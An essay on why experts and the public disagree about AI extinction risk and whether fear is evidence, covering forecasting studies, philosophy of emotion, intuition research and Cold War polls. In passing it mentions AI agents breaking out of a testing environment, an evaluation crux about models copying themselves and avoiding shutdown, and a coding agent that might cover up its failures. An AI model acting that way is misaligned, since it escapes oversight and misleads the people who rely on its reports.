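| Kind of premise | Share of root disagreements | Share of all premises | What LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree about |
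|---|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 40.1% | 28.6% | Whether many good AI systems could make a catastrophic failure recoverable |
| Forecast | 25.7% | 10.7% | Whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace |
| Fact | 19.0% | 38.6% | Whether the history of countermeasures applies to a risk with no second chance |
| Value | 11.1% | 16.6% | Nothing, since both treat extinction as unacceptable |

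Definitions account for the remaining disagreements. Guests talked mostly about facts but disagreed mostly about what causes what and what will happen next.

When Koçak and colleagues applied the same method to arguments about AI companions, values made up about a third of the disagreements, so the method can detect conflicts over values. Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of 200 arguments the models extracted. The models may still have missed some value conflicts, because people often leave their values unstated. A more serious limit is that all the speakers were guests of one podcast host, and people who get invited to talk about AI for hours may disagree about different things from people who answer polls.

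Values do seem to matter among the public. Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, experience, and innovation*, found that Americans' concern about AI was related to whether they favored precaution or unrestricted innovation, as well as to their trust in science and their experience with chatbots. This is compatible with the podcast findings, because people who agree on how likely a harm is can still disagree on how much caution it calls for.

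Evidence can help settle disagreements about causes and forecasts, so informed people might converge if they talked for long enough. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an attempt at this in April and May 2023, with 11 people concerned about AI and 11 skeptics. All of the concerned participants were experts in relevant fields. Nine of the skeptics were "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting world events, and the other two were experts.

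Over eight weeks, they read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, which here meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. From start to end, the concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

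Even this slight convergence wasn't all due to the discussion. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed the change to policymakers and the public paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining gap.

Despite their different estimates, both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically relevant kinds of thinking by 2100. They also gave similar odds of at least one very bad outcome over the next thousand years, from a list that included extinction, the loss of half the population and widespread misery. The skeptics put the chance at 30% and the concerned group at 40%. But the concerned group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the skeptics'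 was 2450. The groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone and how well society would respond.

Participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change a person's mind about the main dispute. They wanted ones that would be answered by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The organizers calculated that the answer would narrow a typical gap of 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

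That is an average over both possible answers, and a particular answer can matter much more. In an illustration from the Forecasting Research Institute, a concerned participant whose estimate is 25% considers a question with a 20% chance of being answered "yes". A "yes" would lower her estimate to 6.2%, and a "no" would raise it to 29.7%.

The groups also wanted different evidence. The questions most likely to change the concerned participants' estimates were mostly about alignment research. The skeptics' questions were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power, because they put little trust in theoretical arguments with many steps. The skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. OpenAI's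 agents have since broken out of a testing environment, so it would be informative to ask the same 22 people whether that changed their estimates.

The reasons people give for a belief may not be what caused it. Someone might find the idea of thinking machines creepy at 15, read about them for ten years and then defend her fear with forecasts. She might now believe it because of the forecasts, or she might keep believing it even if every one of them failed. Koçak and colleagues make no claim about why speakers argue as they do. The Forecasting Research Institute leaves open how much its participants' views came from explicit arguments and how much from worldviews that are hard to put into words or motives unrelated to the truth.

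Temperament may have played a part even here. The skeptics met more deadlines and spent longer on each question, and the organizers wondered whether they were more conscientious. Some early reviewers suggested that the concerned group was more open to new experiences. These are guesses based on how people behaved during the project. Most of the skeptics were also superforecasters, who presumably got good at forecasting partly by being diligent, so the difference may not hold for skeptics in general.

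### Friends and colleagues

For both groups in the collaboration, whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk was a highly informative crux, meaning a question whose answer could shift their own views. People may want to fit in with their friends, or they may reason that thoughtful friends who changed their minds have probably learned something important. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks the second explanation is more likely but couldn't distinguish between the two.

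People also choose their surroundings partly because of what they already believe. Someone who thinks AI might kill everyone has a strong reason to work on AI safety, while someone who thinks the danger is imaginary will probably do something else. Safety researchers would therefore be more worried than other experts even if they never influenced each other. Selection also shaped the collaboration's concerned group. Its members were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, and by people in the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common.

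The same filter affects AI companies. People who think it wrong to build advanced AI are less likely to apply, though some worried people join because they hope to make it safer. Resignations also change the mix of views. If 30 of a laboratory's 100 employees are very worried and 10 of those 30 quit, the proportion of very worried staff falls from 30% to 22%, although nobody has changed their mind.

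Colleagues also influence each other. A new employee at an AI company hears her co-workers' arguments, may see systems that the public hasn't seen, and starts to depend on the company for her income. A new safety researcher also hears mostly one side, and her job depends on people thinking the problem is serious. To find out how much of the difference comes from selection and how much from influence, researchers would have to question people before they enter either job and again a few years later.

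### The same credence, different feelings

People can also react differently when they agree about the risk. Suppose two sisters both think, for the same reasons, that there is a 10% chance AI will cause human extinction. The older one is mostly calm and the younger one is often frightened. Researchers have studied this kind of difference much less than differences in belief, but several explanations are plausible.

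The older sister may think of extinction as a number or a line on a graph that stops, while the younger one pictures her own street and the people she would try to phone. This fits Rethink Priorities' suggestion that people worry more readily about harms they can easily imagine.

The younger sister also has a four-year-old. A 10% chance of extinction threatens both sisters' lives, but it also threatens her child's, so she has more to lose. Parenthood could also make her worry less, since parents of small children have less time to worry about the future and may avoid the subject because it is unbearable.

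How much control each sister feels she has could also matter. *On pessimism aversion in the context of artificial intelligence*, a study of 543 people from several countries, linked more optimistic views of AI to an internal locus of control, the belief that one controls the course of one's own life. The researchers were studying "AI pessimism aversion", their term for an overly optimistic view that neglects AI's dangers. However, their measure of it overlapped strongly with simple questions about whether people liked or disliked AI, so it may mostly have captured ordinary optimism.

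It is also unclear whether a sense of control would calm someone who already takes the danger seriously. If the older sister works on AI policy, she may feel better because she is doing something about the problem, or worse because every setback feels like her fault. If she thinks she cannot make a difference, she might despair or stop thinking about it.

Finally, the sisters may have heard the argument at different times. Perhaps the older one came across it ten years ago, was miserable for a month and then got used to it, while the younger one first heard it in September. Feelings often respond more to a change in what we expect than to the expectation itself. The person who felt low for a couple of months when AI progressed faster than expected may have recovered without becoming any more hopeful. Likewise, the older sister may feel much as she did before she heard of the problem, and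 still put the risk at 10%.

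## When does a feeling count as evidence?

Both sisters put the risk at 10%, but only the younger one is often frightened. Her fear may come from picturing her own street, or from having a small child. It may also come from something about AI that she has noticed and can't put into words. In that case her 10% leaves something out, and her fear is extra evidence.

People do sometimes notice a danger before they can explain how. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could pick out babies with life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses couldn't explain how they did it. Researchers then questioned them about particular babies and found a range of warning signs, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection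 in adults. A nurse's worry was good evidence even before anyone could give the reasons for it.

### Fear as a perception of danger

Suppose a huge dog leaps towards you and you feel afraid. The philosopher Christine Tappolet argues in *Emotion and Perception* (2016) that fear like this is a kind of perception. When nothing interferes with it, fear makes you aware that the dog is dangerous, just as sight makes you aware of the dog's color.

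Tappolet points out that fear and sight have a lot in common: you don't choose to have either, both usually respond to something in your surroundings, and both can be correct or mistaken. Fear also varies in strength, much as danger does. Intense fear may be right for a furious bull and wrong for a mildly irritated cow. If she is right, being afraid of a dog gives you some justification for believing it is dangerous, though further information can overturn that justification. She calls this a minimal status that is not difficult to attain.

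Fear often persists when people know better. Someone can be terrified of an angry tiger while knowing that it is behind solid iron bars. Such cases are an obvious objection to Tappolet's theory, but she thinks they support it because sight works the same way. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length still look unequal after you have measured them. In *Emotions, Perceptions, and Emotional Illusions* she classes fears that conflict with a person's judgment as perceptual illusions of a sort. The judgment can also be wrong. A man walking down a street at night may decide there is nothing to be afraid of, feel afraid anyway, and be in danger.

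The philosopher Bennett Helm raised a harder version of the objection. Nobody is irrational for seeing a straight stick as bent in water, but there seems to be something irrational about staying afraid of a thing you judge to be harmless. Tappolet replies that people can change what they are disposed to fear, at least slowly, whereas they can't retrain their eyes to see the stick as straight, so it makes sense to hold them responsible for their fears. To show how flexible fear can be, she gives the example of young rhesus monkeys, which come to fear snakes only after seeing other monkeys frightened by them.

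The problem with this reply is that if people can pick up fears from those around them, they can also pick up fears of harmless things. The young monkey benefits from the fear it learned because snakes are dangerous to monkeys. If a person's friends all dread AI, or all laugh at it, her feelings about AI will be only as good a guide to the risk as theirs.

The bigger problem for the sleepless reader is that she has never encountered a superintelligent AI system, so her fear rests on her beliefs and imagination. Tappolet accepts that a fear of this kind is justified only if the beliefs behind it are. If a trustworthy friend has told you that a fierce-looking dog is a toothless puppy, and you fear its teeth anyway, your fear is unjustified. Likewise, fear based on the argument for extinction risk is no better founded than the argument, and it adds no further evidence even if the argument is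 strong.

Tappolet also concedes that emotions misfire more often than not, because people are afraid of many harmless things. This is consistent with her claim, which is only that fear can make people aware of danger when it is working properly. But it is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use fear as evidence, because the likelihood ratio depends on how often people are afraid when there is nothing to fear.

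### Fear as a prompt to look for reasons

In a summary of his book for the blog Imperfect Cognitions (2016), the philosopher Michael Brady explains why he thinks the comparison with sight is misleading. When you see a car in the outside lane, you normally just believe it is there. When you feel afraid of a bull in a field, you want to know whether it is dangerous, and you can't easily think about anything else until you find out. On Brady's account, fear is never a sufficient reason by itself to believe the bull is dangerous, but it is useful because it keeps your attention on the bull while you look for reasons.

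In Brady's example, which Monteleone describes in a review of *Emotional Insight*, terror may lead you to notice a lion's claws and teeth. Until then, your fear can serve as what Brady calls a proxy for the reasons you haven't found yet. Once you know about the claws and teeth, your fear is no further evidence, as with the swimmer who had already seen the shark.

Tappolet answers that people ask for reasons because danger depends on other features. A dog is dangerous because of features like sharp teeth and a short temper, so it is natural to ask about them, but fear can still give some justification before anyone answers. Vahid (2025), in *The perceptual model*, argues that critics who call emotions mere proxies overlook the difference between the reasons there are and the reasons a person possesses. The nurses might illustrate this difference, since the baby had signs of infection whether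 or not anyone could list them, and perhaps the nurse possessed those reasons only by being worried.

The nurses make it hard to maintain that a feeling is never evidence at all, as Monteleone takes Brady to claim. A doctor who knew a nurse's record would be right to order a blood test because the nurse was worried. But Brady seems right that the nurse's worry adds nothing once the doctor has a full list of the signs and has checked the baby for each one. A feeling is extra evidence only while it reflects something that the person's explicit reasoning has left out.

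A feeling can still prompt someone to examine their reasons. The younger sister might ask herself what exactly frightens her and discover that her estimate assumed AI companies would stop in time, which she doesn't really believe. She should then revise her estimate because of what she thinks about the companies. The fear helped her find that reason, but it isn't additional evidence.

Brady admits that people who go looking for reasons tend to find the ones that confirm their first reaction. Monteleone thinks the problem is worse, because some emotional people aren't looking for the truth at all. A dangerous driver who gets honked at may become angry to shift the blame, and he may be very ingenious at finding faults in the other driver. Similarly, a frightened reader can spend the night collecting alarming posts about AI, while an amused one collects failed predictions of doom. Such searches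 provide little evidence about the risk if they could only have confirmed the reader's first reaction.

Boredom has a different drawback. Tappolet notes that when people are bored at a concert, their attention drifts from the music. The reader who got bored after a few pages stopped reading, so if he misjudged the argument, he is less likely to find out.

### Fears that fit but do no good

People often criticize a feeling about AI as unhelpful or unseemly and conclude that it must be mistaken. In 2000 the philosophers Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson warned against this kind of inference. As Yao explains, they separated whether an emotion is morally proper from whether it is fitting. Anyone who argues directly from the first to the second may be committing what they named the "moralistic fallacy". For instance, it might be mean to envy a friend's success, but if the friend has something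 good that you lack, your envy may still be fitting.

Fear of extinction is unpleasant, can spoil a parent's evenings with a child, and may not make anybody safer. Those are good reasons to want to be rid of it, but they don't show that the danger is small. People who think the danger is large can make the same mistake. Joking about the deaths of eight billion people may be callous, but that doesn't make the deaths any more likely.

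*Toward a strong normativity of fear in Hans Jonas and Aristotle* (2025) gives the example of parents who tell a child not to fear the monsters under the bed, meaning that there are no monsters. A friend who tells the sleepless reader not to worry about AI may mean that the risk is tiny, or that it is large but lying awake won't help. She should ask him which, because only the first would be a reason to lower her estimate.

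### How hunches become reliable

Kahneman and Klein wanted to know why the nurses' hunches were good evidence when many people's hunches are not. Klein had spent much of his career studying professionals whose intuitions worked well, such as the commanders of firefighting crews. Kahneman had spent much of his on experiments in which people's intuitions went wrong. They expected to disagree about many things but ended up agreeing about most of them.

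They treat skilled intuition as recognition. Something in a situation matches a pattern in a person's memory, and the person doesn't need to know what matched. For this to work, the situation must contain signs that reliably predict what happens next, and the person must have had enough practice and feedback to learn them. Buildings about to collapse in a fire very probably give early signs, and an experienced commander has seen many fires. But a trader can watch a stock for 20 years without learning to predict it, because if public information could predict the price, the price would already reflect it. The trader gets plenty of feedback, but as Larrick and Feiler note in *Expertise in Decision Making*, experience can provide accurate feedback only if the task is predictable.

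The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls an environment "kind" if people get accurate and reliable feedback in it, and "wicked" if the feedback is absent or biased. Learning Spy's *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (2015) gives his example of a kind environment, weather forecasting, where a meteorologist who predicts rain for tomorrow finds out the next day whether she was right. Kahneman and Klein retell one of his examples of a wicked environment, in which an early 20th-century physician often had a hunch that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling the patient's tongue, and he didn't wash his hands between patients. Many of them then caught typhoid from him, which made his hunches look accurate.

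The physician presumably felt very sure of himself, but Kahneman and Klein conclude that people can't tell from how an intuition feels whether it comes from skill. As a young man in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt strongly that he knew how each one would turn out. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, yet he remained just as convinced about each new candidate.

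Such false convictions can arise when people answer an easier question than the one they were asked. Most people who are told that a student could read fluently at age four guess that she will graduate with grades about as impressive as her early reading, although the two are not closely related. Someone who wonders how likely extinction is might likewise pick a number that matches how horrible it sounds.

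### A firefighter's alarm and a reader's alarm

A fire commander who feels that a floor is about to give way has been in many burning buildings. Some floors gave way and most didn't, so he has had the chance to learn what tends to happen before a collapse. Even his instincts have limits, though. Kahneman and Klein mention firefighters in a skyscraper whose structure had lost its heat shielding, a situation they had never had the chance to learn about.

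The sleepless reader has had no practice judging whether an AI system will wipe out a species. She reacted to a piece of writing, and she may have some skill at telling when a writer is careless or evasive, since she has been reading and talking to people all her life. Her reaction would then be weak evidence about the writer and very indirect evidence about the risk. Even this skill is doubtful when the writer is a stranger, because she rarely finds out whether she was right to trust one.

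Some people's feelings about AI have a better basis. An engineer who gives tasks to an AI coding agent all day, for example, may see thousands of results a year, and she often learns within minutes whether the code works. If she feels uneasy when the agent reports success, perhaps because the report came too quickly, her colleagues should check the work even if she can't explain what bothers her.

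But her environment is only partly kind. Companies replace their models often, and the signs she learned from one may not apply to the next. Some faults don't show up for months. If the agent covers up its failures, she will count them as successes and learn to trust it when she shouldn't. She could also make the physician's mistake by pressing an agent with leading questions until it produces something sinister, and treating this as proof that her suspicion was right. Companies can make such environments kinder, for example by recording every failure and telling staff quickly. In *Kindness, Wickedness and Safety*, Brooker (2019), an engineer at Amazon Web Services, argued in general terms for building kind systems.

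Even if the engineer's unease is reliable, it is reliable only about a narrow question. Kahneman and Klein think most professionals have "fractionated expertise", meaning that they are skilled at some of their tasks and not at others. Auditors, for example, may be good with hard data such as accounts receivable and much worse at spotting signs of fraud. The engineer's unease is good evidence that today's agent has botched its task. It is weaker evidence about how well companies can control their agents in general, and weaker still about the risk of extinction, which depends partly on that control. She also has no practice with systems more capable than she is.

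Other parts of the AI question fall in between. People who predict how AI systems will score on particular tests learn within months whether they were right, so some of them may develop good instincts about the pace of progress. Former regulators may have a good feel for how slowly agencies move. But predicting how governments and companies will handle AI over several decades looks much more like the long-term political forecasting that the psychologist Philip Tetlock studied, where experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein consider such forecasting impossible, and ask how the 20th century would have gone if the fertilized eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female.

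If nobody has had the practice needed for a reliable hunch about extinction, then a strong feeling that everything will be fine is also unreliable. The lack of reliable hunches therefore doesn't show that the risk is small.

### How much a fright should change a credence

The size of the effect is easy to calculate once we know the likelihood ratio. Suppose a reader starts with a credence of 30% that the risk is high, by which she means at least a 10% chance of extinction this century, and that she has a 60% chance of being frightened if the risk is high and a 50% chance if it is low. These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured the real ones. The likelihood ratio is then 60 divided by 50, or 1.2.

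Of 1,000 readers in her position, the risk would be high for 300, and 180 of those would be frightened. It would be low for the other 700, and 350 of those would be frightened. The risk would be high for 180 of the 530 frightened readers, or about 34%. Her fright should therefore raise her credence that the risk is high from 30% to about 34%.

A fire commander's alarm would be much stronger evidence. If he feels alarmed in half of the buildings that are about to collapse and in only 5% of the others, the ratio is 10. Starting from the same 30%, he should be about 81% confident that the building will collapse. The table shows other cases that also start from 30%.

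| Reaction | Chance of it if the claim is true | Chance of it if the claim is false | Likelihood ratio | Credence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commander's alarm | 50% | 5% | 10 | 81% |
| Reader's fright | 60% | 50% | 1.2 | 34% |
| Fright caused only by an argument already weighed | 60% | 60% | 1 | 30% |
| Same reader stays calm | 40% | 50% | 0.8 | 26% |
| Very anxious reader stays calm | 5% | 10% | 0.5 | 18% |

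If being frightened is evidence for a high risk, staying calm must be evidence against it, so a reader can't consistently count her fear and dismiss her calm. The last row shows that an unusual reaction can be more informative than a typical one. The very anxious reader has a 95% chance of being frightened if the risk is high and a 90% chance if it is low. Her fear is therefore weak evidence, with a ratio of only about 1.06, and she learns more on the rare occasions when she hears a warning and feels fine.

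Fear may be more likely when the risk is high, because a real danger might produce better arguments, more incidents and more worried insiders, all of which frighten people. But the reader may have already taken these into account, in which case her fear is not new evidence. Suppose an argument persuades her to raise her estimate of the risk from 15% to 30%, and then she notices that her hands are shaking. If only the argument caused the shaking, her hands would shake after she read it whether the risk was high or low. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and she should stay at 30%.

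This double counting can add up. If she treated five bad nights as separate pieces of evidence, each with a ratio of 1.2, she would go from 30% to about 52% without having learned anything. A reader who did the same with five calm nights, at 0.8 each, would fall to about 12%. A feeling that keeps coming back is redundant evidence, and Kahneman and Klein observe that evidence that is both flimsy and redundant tends to make people overconfident.

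More realistic ratios would have to come from experiments on whether frightened people judge risks more accurately. Multiplying the ratios of many frightened people would also be wrong, since they may all have read the same article.

### Hans Jonas and the heuristics of fear

The philosopher Hans Jonas (1903–1993) worried that modern technology endangered humanity's future. He recommended a "heuristics of fear", meaning that people should use fear to find out what they ought to protect. He also thought that they should give more weight to prophecies of doom than to prophecies of bliss.

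*A Reading of the conception of man in Hans Jonas' works* (2004) says that people notice the value of something only when it is under threat. This seems true at least some of the time. A parent who grieves more for one small boy than for humanity's long future may have learned something about their own priorities. They would have learned it even if the risk were negligible, so the grief is evidence about what the parent values, not about the risk from AI.

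Jonas's preference for bad prophecies makes much more sense as a rule for acting cautiously than as advice about what to believe, because a prediction doesn't become more probable by being grim. A review in the Claremont Review of Books stresses that prediction has a practical purpose for Jonas. It quotes him as writing that a prophecy of doom "is made to avert its coming", and that it would be unjust to mock the alarmists afterwards because things turned out all right. According to a summary of Jonas's chapter *The Heuristics of Fear*, he hoped to be a Cassandra in reverse, someone whose warnings people believe and therefore keep from coming true.

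People can act cautiously on a low credence. A woman who gets out of bed for a smoke alarm, knowing that the chance of a fire is only about 3%, doesn't need to tell herself that it is 50%. If she did, she might also jump from an upstairs window, which would be reasonable in some fires but not when there is a 97% chance of a false alarm. Caution belongs in the choice of what to do, where she can weigh the downsides of each precaution against the harm it might prevent. If she has already raised her credence to be on the safe side, she counts the same caution twice.

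Jonas's rule also makes it harder to learn which fears to trust. When people heed a warning and the disaster doesn't happen, they often can't tell whether heeding it saved them or the warning was wrong from the start. This is a wicked environment in Hogarth's sense, but following the rule may still be better than waiting to find out whether everyone dies.

The rule gives less guidance when there is more than one prophecy of doom. Some people fear that AI companies will build a superintelligence nobody can control. Others fear that if careful countries hold back, a dictatorship will build it first and rule permanently. Both outcomes would be existential catastrophes, and some precautions against one could make the other more likely. To choose between those precautions, a government would need to know roughly how probable each outcome is, and it can't infer that from which is more frightening.

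## Does fear make people better judges of risk?

Fear would deserve more weight if frightened people judged risks more accurately than calm people do. For decades, psychologists have made volunteers feel afraid, angry or happy to see how their risk estimates change. They have checked much less often whether the new estimates were more accurate.

Suppose a woman picks 100 wild mushrooms, of which 10 are poisonous. She is calm, and she throws away 5 of the poisonous ones and 9 of the 90 harmless ones. Then a friend falls ill after eating mushrooms. On her next trip she picks the same mix, but throws away 9 of the 10 poisonous ones and 54 of the 90 harmless ones. Her fear may have saved her life. But she was five times as likely to reject a poisonous mushroom as a harmless one when she was calm, and now she is only one and a half times as likely, so her suspicion of a mushroom is weaker evidence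 that it is poisonous.

Fear could make people better judges of risk by correcting estimates that were too low, or by helping them tell large dangers from small ones. Most of the evidence is about whether fear raises estimates.

### How feelings get into estimates

People tend to judge the things they like as safe and the things they dislike as dangerous. The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues call this the affect heuristic. Risky activities often have large benefits, since people would hardly put up with the risks otherwise, yet people usually judge activities with high benefits to be low in risk. When Slovic's group told people about the benefits of a technology such as nuclear power but nothing about its risks, many of them also lowered their estimates of the risks. Similarly, someone who loves using a chatbot might think extinction is less likely, and someone whose boss has replaced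 her with one might think it is more likely.

George Loewenstein and his colleagues proposed in 2001 that feelings can also affect decisions without first changing a person's estimate of the risk. On this view, which they called "risk as feelings", a person's fear at the moment of deciding can conflict with her judgment of the risk, and she often acts on the fear. One reason is that feelings respond strongly to how vivid an outcome is and only weakly to how probable it is. Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay to avoid a painful electric shock. The typical answer was $7 for a 1% chance of the shock and $10 for a 99% chance. For the same chances of losing $20, the typical answers were $1 and $18. The payments were hypothetical, but if dread of extinction works like dread of the shock, a person may feel much the same whether she believes the risk is 1% or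 50%.

A feeling can also have a cause unrelated to the question being judged. Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore suggested in 1983 that people ask themselves "How do I feel about it?" and mistake an existing mood for a reaction to the question. They phoned people on sunny and rainy days and asked how satisfied they were with their lives. People reported less satisfaction on rainy days, unless the interviewer had first asked about the weather. Once people had noticed a likely cause of their low mood, they seemed to stop treating the mood as evidence about their lives.

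The study had fewer than a hundred participants. In 2013 Richard Lucas and Nicole Lawless compared weather records with the answers of more than a million Americans and found no reliable effect of the day's weather on life satisfaction. If rain doesn't normally lower people's answers, noticing the rain can't restore them. It still makes sense for someone who reads about AI extinction after a terrible day at work to ask where their mood came from, but there is little reason to expect the question to remove a large error.

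### Frightening people in the laboratory

In 1983 Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky gave students short stories written like newspaper reports, then asked them to estimate how many people die each year from various causes. Students who had read about one person's death gave higher estimates. The researchers were surprised that the estimates rose about as much for causes unrelated to the story. After reading about a fatal fire, students gave higher estimates for leukemia as well as for fires. A sad story in which nobody died had a similar effect, and a cheerful story lowered the estimates.

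One stranger's death in a fire is not evidence of how common leukemia is, so the students had not learned anything that justified changing their estimates. The estimates also rose for all the risks, which can't help anyone tell large risks from small ones. But in 2000 David DeSteno and his colleagues found that sad people mainly raised their estimates for sad events and angry people for infuriating ones, so the effect is probably less general than it first seemed.

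Fear and anger are both unpleasant, but Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner found in 2001 that they shift people's estimates of risk in opposite directions. Fearful people expected more bad events in their own futures and preferred safer options. Angry people were more optimistic and took more risks, much like happy people. Lerner and Keltner argued that this is because fear comes with a sense of uncertainty and helplessness, whereas anger comes with a sense of certainty and control.

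Lerner and three colleagues tested this outside the laboratory about two months after the attacks of September 11, 2001. They asked a representative sample of 973 Americans, aged 13 to 88, to write about what made them afraid, angry or sad about the attacks. Those asked to write about fear gave higher estimates of future risks and planned more precautions than those asked to write about anger. People who were already more fearful differed in the same way from people who were already more angry.

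This study also gives a rough check on accuracy. On average, participants put their own chance of being hurt in a terrorist attack over the next year at about 20%, and the average American's at nearly 50%. Even a rate of 20% would have meant more than 50 million victims, so everybody's estimates were far too high. The angry people's estimates were closer to the truth because they were lower, not because anger gave them insight into terrorism. If people had been underestimating the danger, the fearful people's higher estimates would have been more accurate.

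In 2020 Shannon Wake, Jolie Wormwood and Ajay Satpute combined 136 results from studies with 9,544 participants and found that more fear went with higher risk estimates and fewer risky choices. The average correlation was 0.22, about as strong as the link in Field's survey between experts' knowledge of instrumental convergence and their concern about AI. With a correlation of that size, many frightened people are still less cautious than the typical person. The results varied a lot from study to study, and the link was stronger in people with clinical anxiety. Some of the studies only measured how anxious people already were, so the average doesn't show how much a sudden fright changes an estimate.

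Some experiments have found no such effect. In *Relief from incidental fear evokes exuberant risk taking*, participants gambled, sometimes under threat of an electric shock. The researchers found no clear evidence that people took fewer risks while they were afraid. People usually treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller, and the results hinted that fear reduced this distortion. That would be one of the few laboratory signs of fear improving judgment, but the effect was not statistically significant.

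How people habitually deal with emotion may explain some of the variation. *Fear From Afar, Not So Risky After All* reports three studies of "distancing", which means viewing a situation from outside. In one, fearful people took fewer risks if they seldom distanced themselves, but more if they often did. In another, the researchers induced fear or anger, and which emotion they induced made no overall difference to participants' risk preferences or estimates. However, an exploratory analysis suggested that distancing made estimates more optimistic by reducing fear. Distancing might therefore help a sleepless reader get some rest, but the resulting lower estimate wouldn't necessarily be more accurate.

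Imagining a disaster doesn't reliably raise estimates of its risk either. *A Terrible Future* compared people who had imagined a bombing and an armed attack with people who hadn't, about 220 in all. An exploratory analysis found no significant difference in how risky the two groups thought such attacks were. Results like this are evidence against the claim that frightened people must have inflated their estimates of AI risk by picturing it.

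Fear is also a poor measure of how large a disaster would be. In four experiments in *The Risks We Dread*, people rated how afraid they would be of a disease, a release of poisonous fumes or an earthquake that would kill 10, 100 or 1,000 people in their town. They were more afraid of 100 deaths than of 10 (by 1.4 points on a scale from 0 to 10 for the disease), but no more afraid of 1,000 than of 100. Fear that stops growing at 100 deaths can't help anyone compare a catastrophe that kills a million people with one that kills eight billion.

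Frightening people is fairly easy. Carey, McDermott and Sarma (2013), in *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior*, reviewed 13 experiments with threatening messages about dangerous driving. Among the 619 people whose fear was measured, the messages had a large effect, with a correlation of 0.64 between seeing one and feeling afraid. Those messages were about a real danger, but a skilled writer could presumably also frighten readers about an imaginary one, and their fear would then mostly reflect the writer's skill.

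### Are gloomy people more realistic?

Studies of brief frights in a laboratory may miss the people who judge risk best, who might be those who are gloomy by nature. Psychologists call a version of this idea depressive realism. It goes back to experiments that Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson published in 1979. Students chose whether to press a button, saw whether a green light came on, and then judged how much control they had over the light. In some versions they had none. Students who weren't depressed often thought they had some, particularly when the light won them money, while the depressed students' judgments were more accurate.

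In *Sadder ≠ Wiser* (2022), Dev, Moore and colleagues repeated the test with two new groups and found no sign in either that people with more depressive symptoms were more realistic. In one group, people with more symptoms overestimated their control. In the other, symptoms didn't predict any particular bias. InsideHook's *Sadly, Depression Might Not Make You More Realistic* reports some dispute about how closely the new study followed the original, so it doesn't prove that the 1979 result was a fluke. But Michael Moore and David Fresco had already combined 75 studies in 2012 and found that depressed people were only very slightly more realistic, and were still somewhat too optimistic on average.

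Even if the 1979 result were reliable, it would be hard to apply to AI. A student who always gives low answers will look perceptive when she has no control over the light, so researchers also need to test her when she has a lot of control. The angry Americans of 2001 looked accurate for a similar reason. And correctly guessing that she can't control a light doesn't show that a person can predict what will happen to humanity, or whether her prediction would be too high or too low.

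The failure of depressive realism shows that gloom doesn't reliably make people accurate. This is little comfort to people who are confident that AI will go well, because it doesn't show that cheerfulness makes people accurate either.

### Fear of nuclear war

The fear induced in laboratory experiments lasts minutes and concerns small stakes. The closest precedent for fear of AI extinction is probably the fear of nuclear war, which lasted for decades and which pollsters began to measure in the 1940s. *Public Expectations of War During the Cold War* (Mueller, 1979) collects about 200 polls that asked Americans whether they expected another world war. *The Cuban Missile Crisis and U.S. Public Opinion* (Smith, 2003) gives the Gallup results for one version of the question, some of which appear below.

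| Date | Expected a world war within five years | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| March 1951 | 76% | China had recently entered the Korean War |
| August 1959 | 19% | A lull before the Soviet leader's visit to America |
| July 1960 | 47% | The Soviets had shot down an American U-2 spy plane |
| September 1961 | 53% | East Germany had just built the Berlin Wall |
| October 1962 | No poll | The Cuban missile crisis |
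| April 1963 | 24% | The crisis had ended peacefully |

The wording changed slightly over the years, and Mueller warns against taking the percentages literally. In 1959, more people expected a world war within five years when asked the usual question than chose atomic war when asked to pick likely events of the next 20 years from a list. Comparisons over time are safer when the wording stays roughly the same.

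Mueller compared the poll results with a measure of how much hostile and friendly behavior by the two sides the New York Times had reported on its front page. More people expect war when a poll asks about a longer period. After he allowed for that, the front-page measure and a few other variables explained about two-thirds of the remaining variation in 160 polls from 1947 to 1963. Americans were more likely to expect war when newspapers were reporting many threats and troop movements.

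This makes their expectations some evidence of danger, because war is more likely when the great powers are threatening each other. But anyone who had already read about the threats in the newspapers would mostly have been counting the same evidence twice if they also counted the public's alarm.

The headlines also left out some of the most dangerous events. On October 27, 1962, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped practice depth charges on a Soviet submarine without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts the captain wanted to fire it, and another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it. The public learned of this decades later.

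Americans were less frightened than people now tend to remember, even by the danger they knew about. The National Opinion Research Center had surveyed several small Illinois communities in the spring of 1962, and it reinterviewed 547 people in two of them between October 27 and November 4. The share who had thought about the atomic bomb or fallout in the past week rose from 28% to 65%. But only about 4% had done anything to make themselves safer, and the share who called themselves very happy rose from 23% to 28%. 45% said the Cuban situation had lowered the chances of war with Russia, and 28% said it had raised them.

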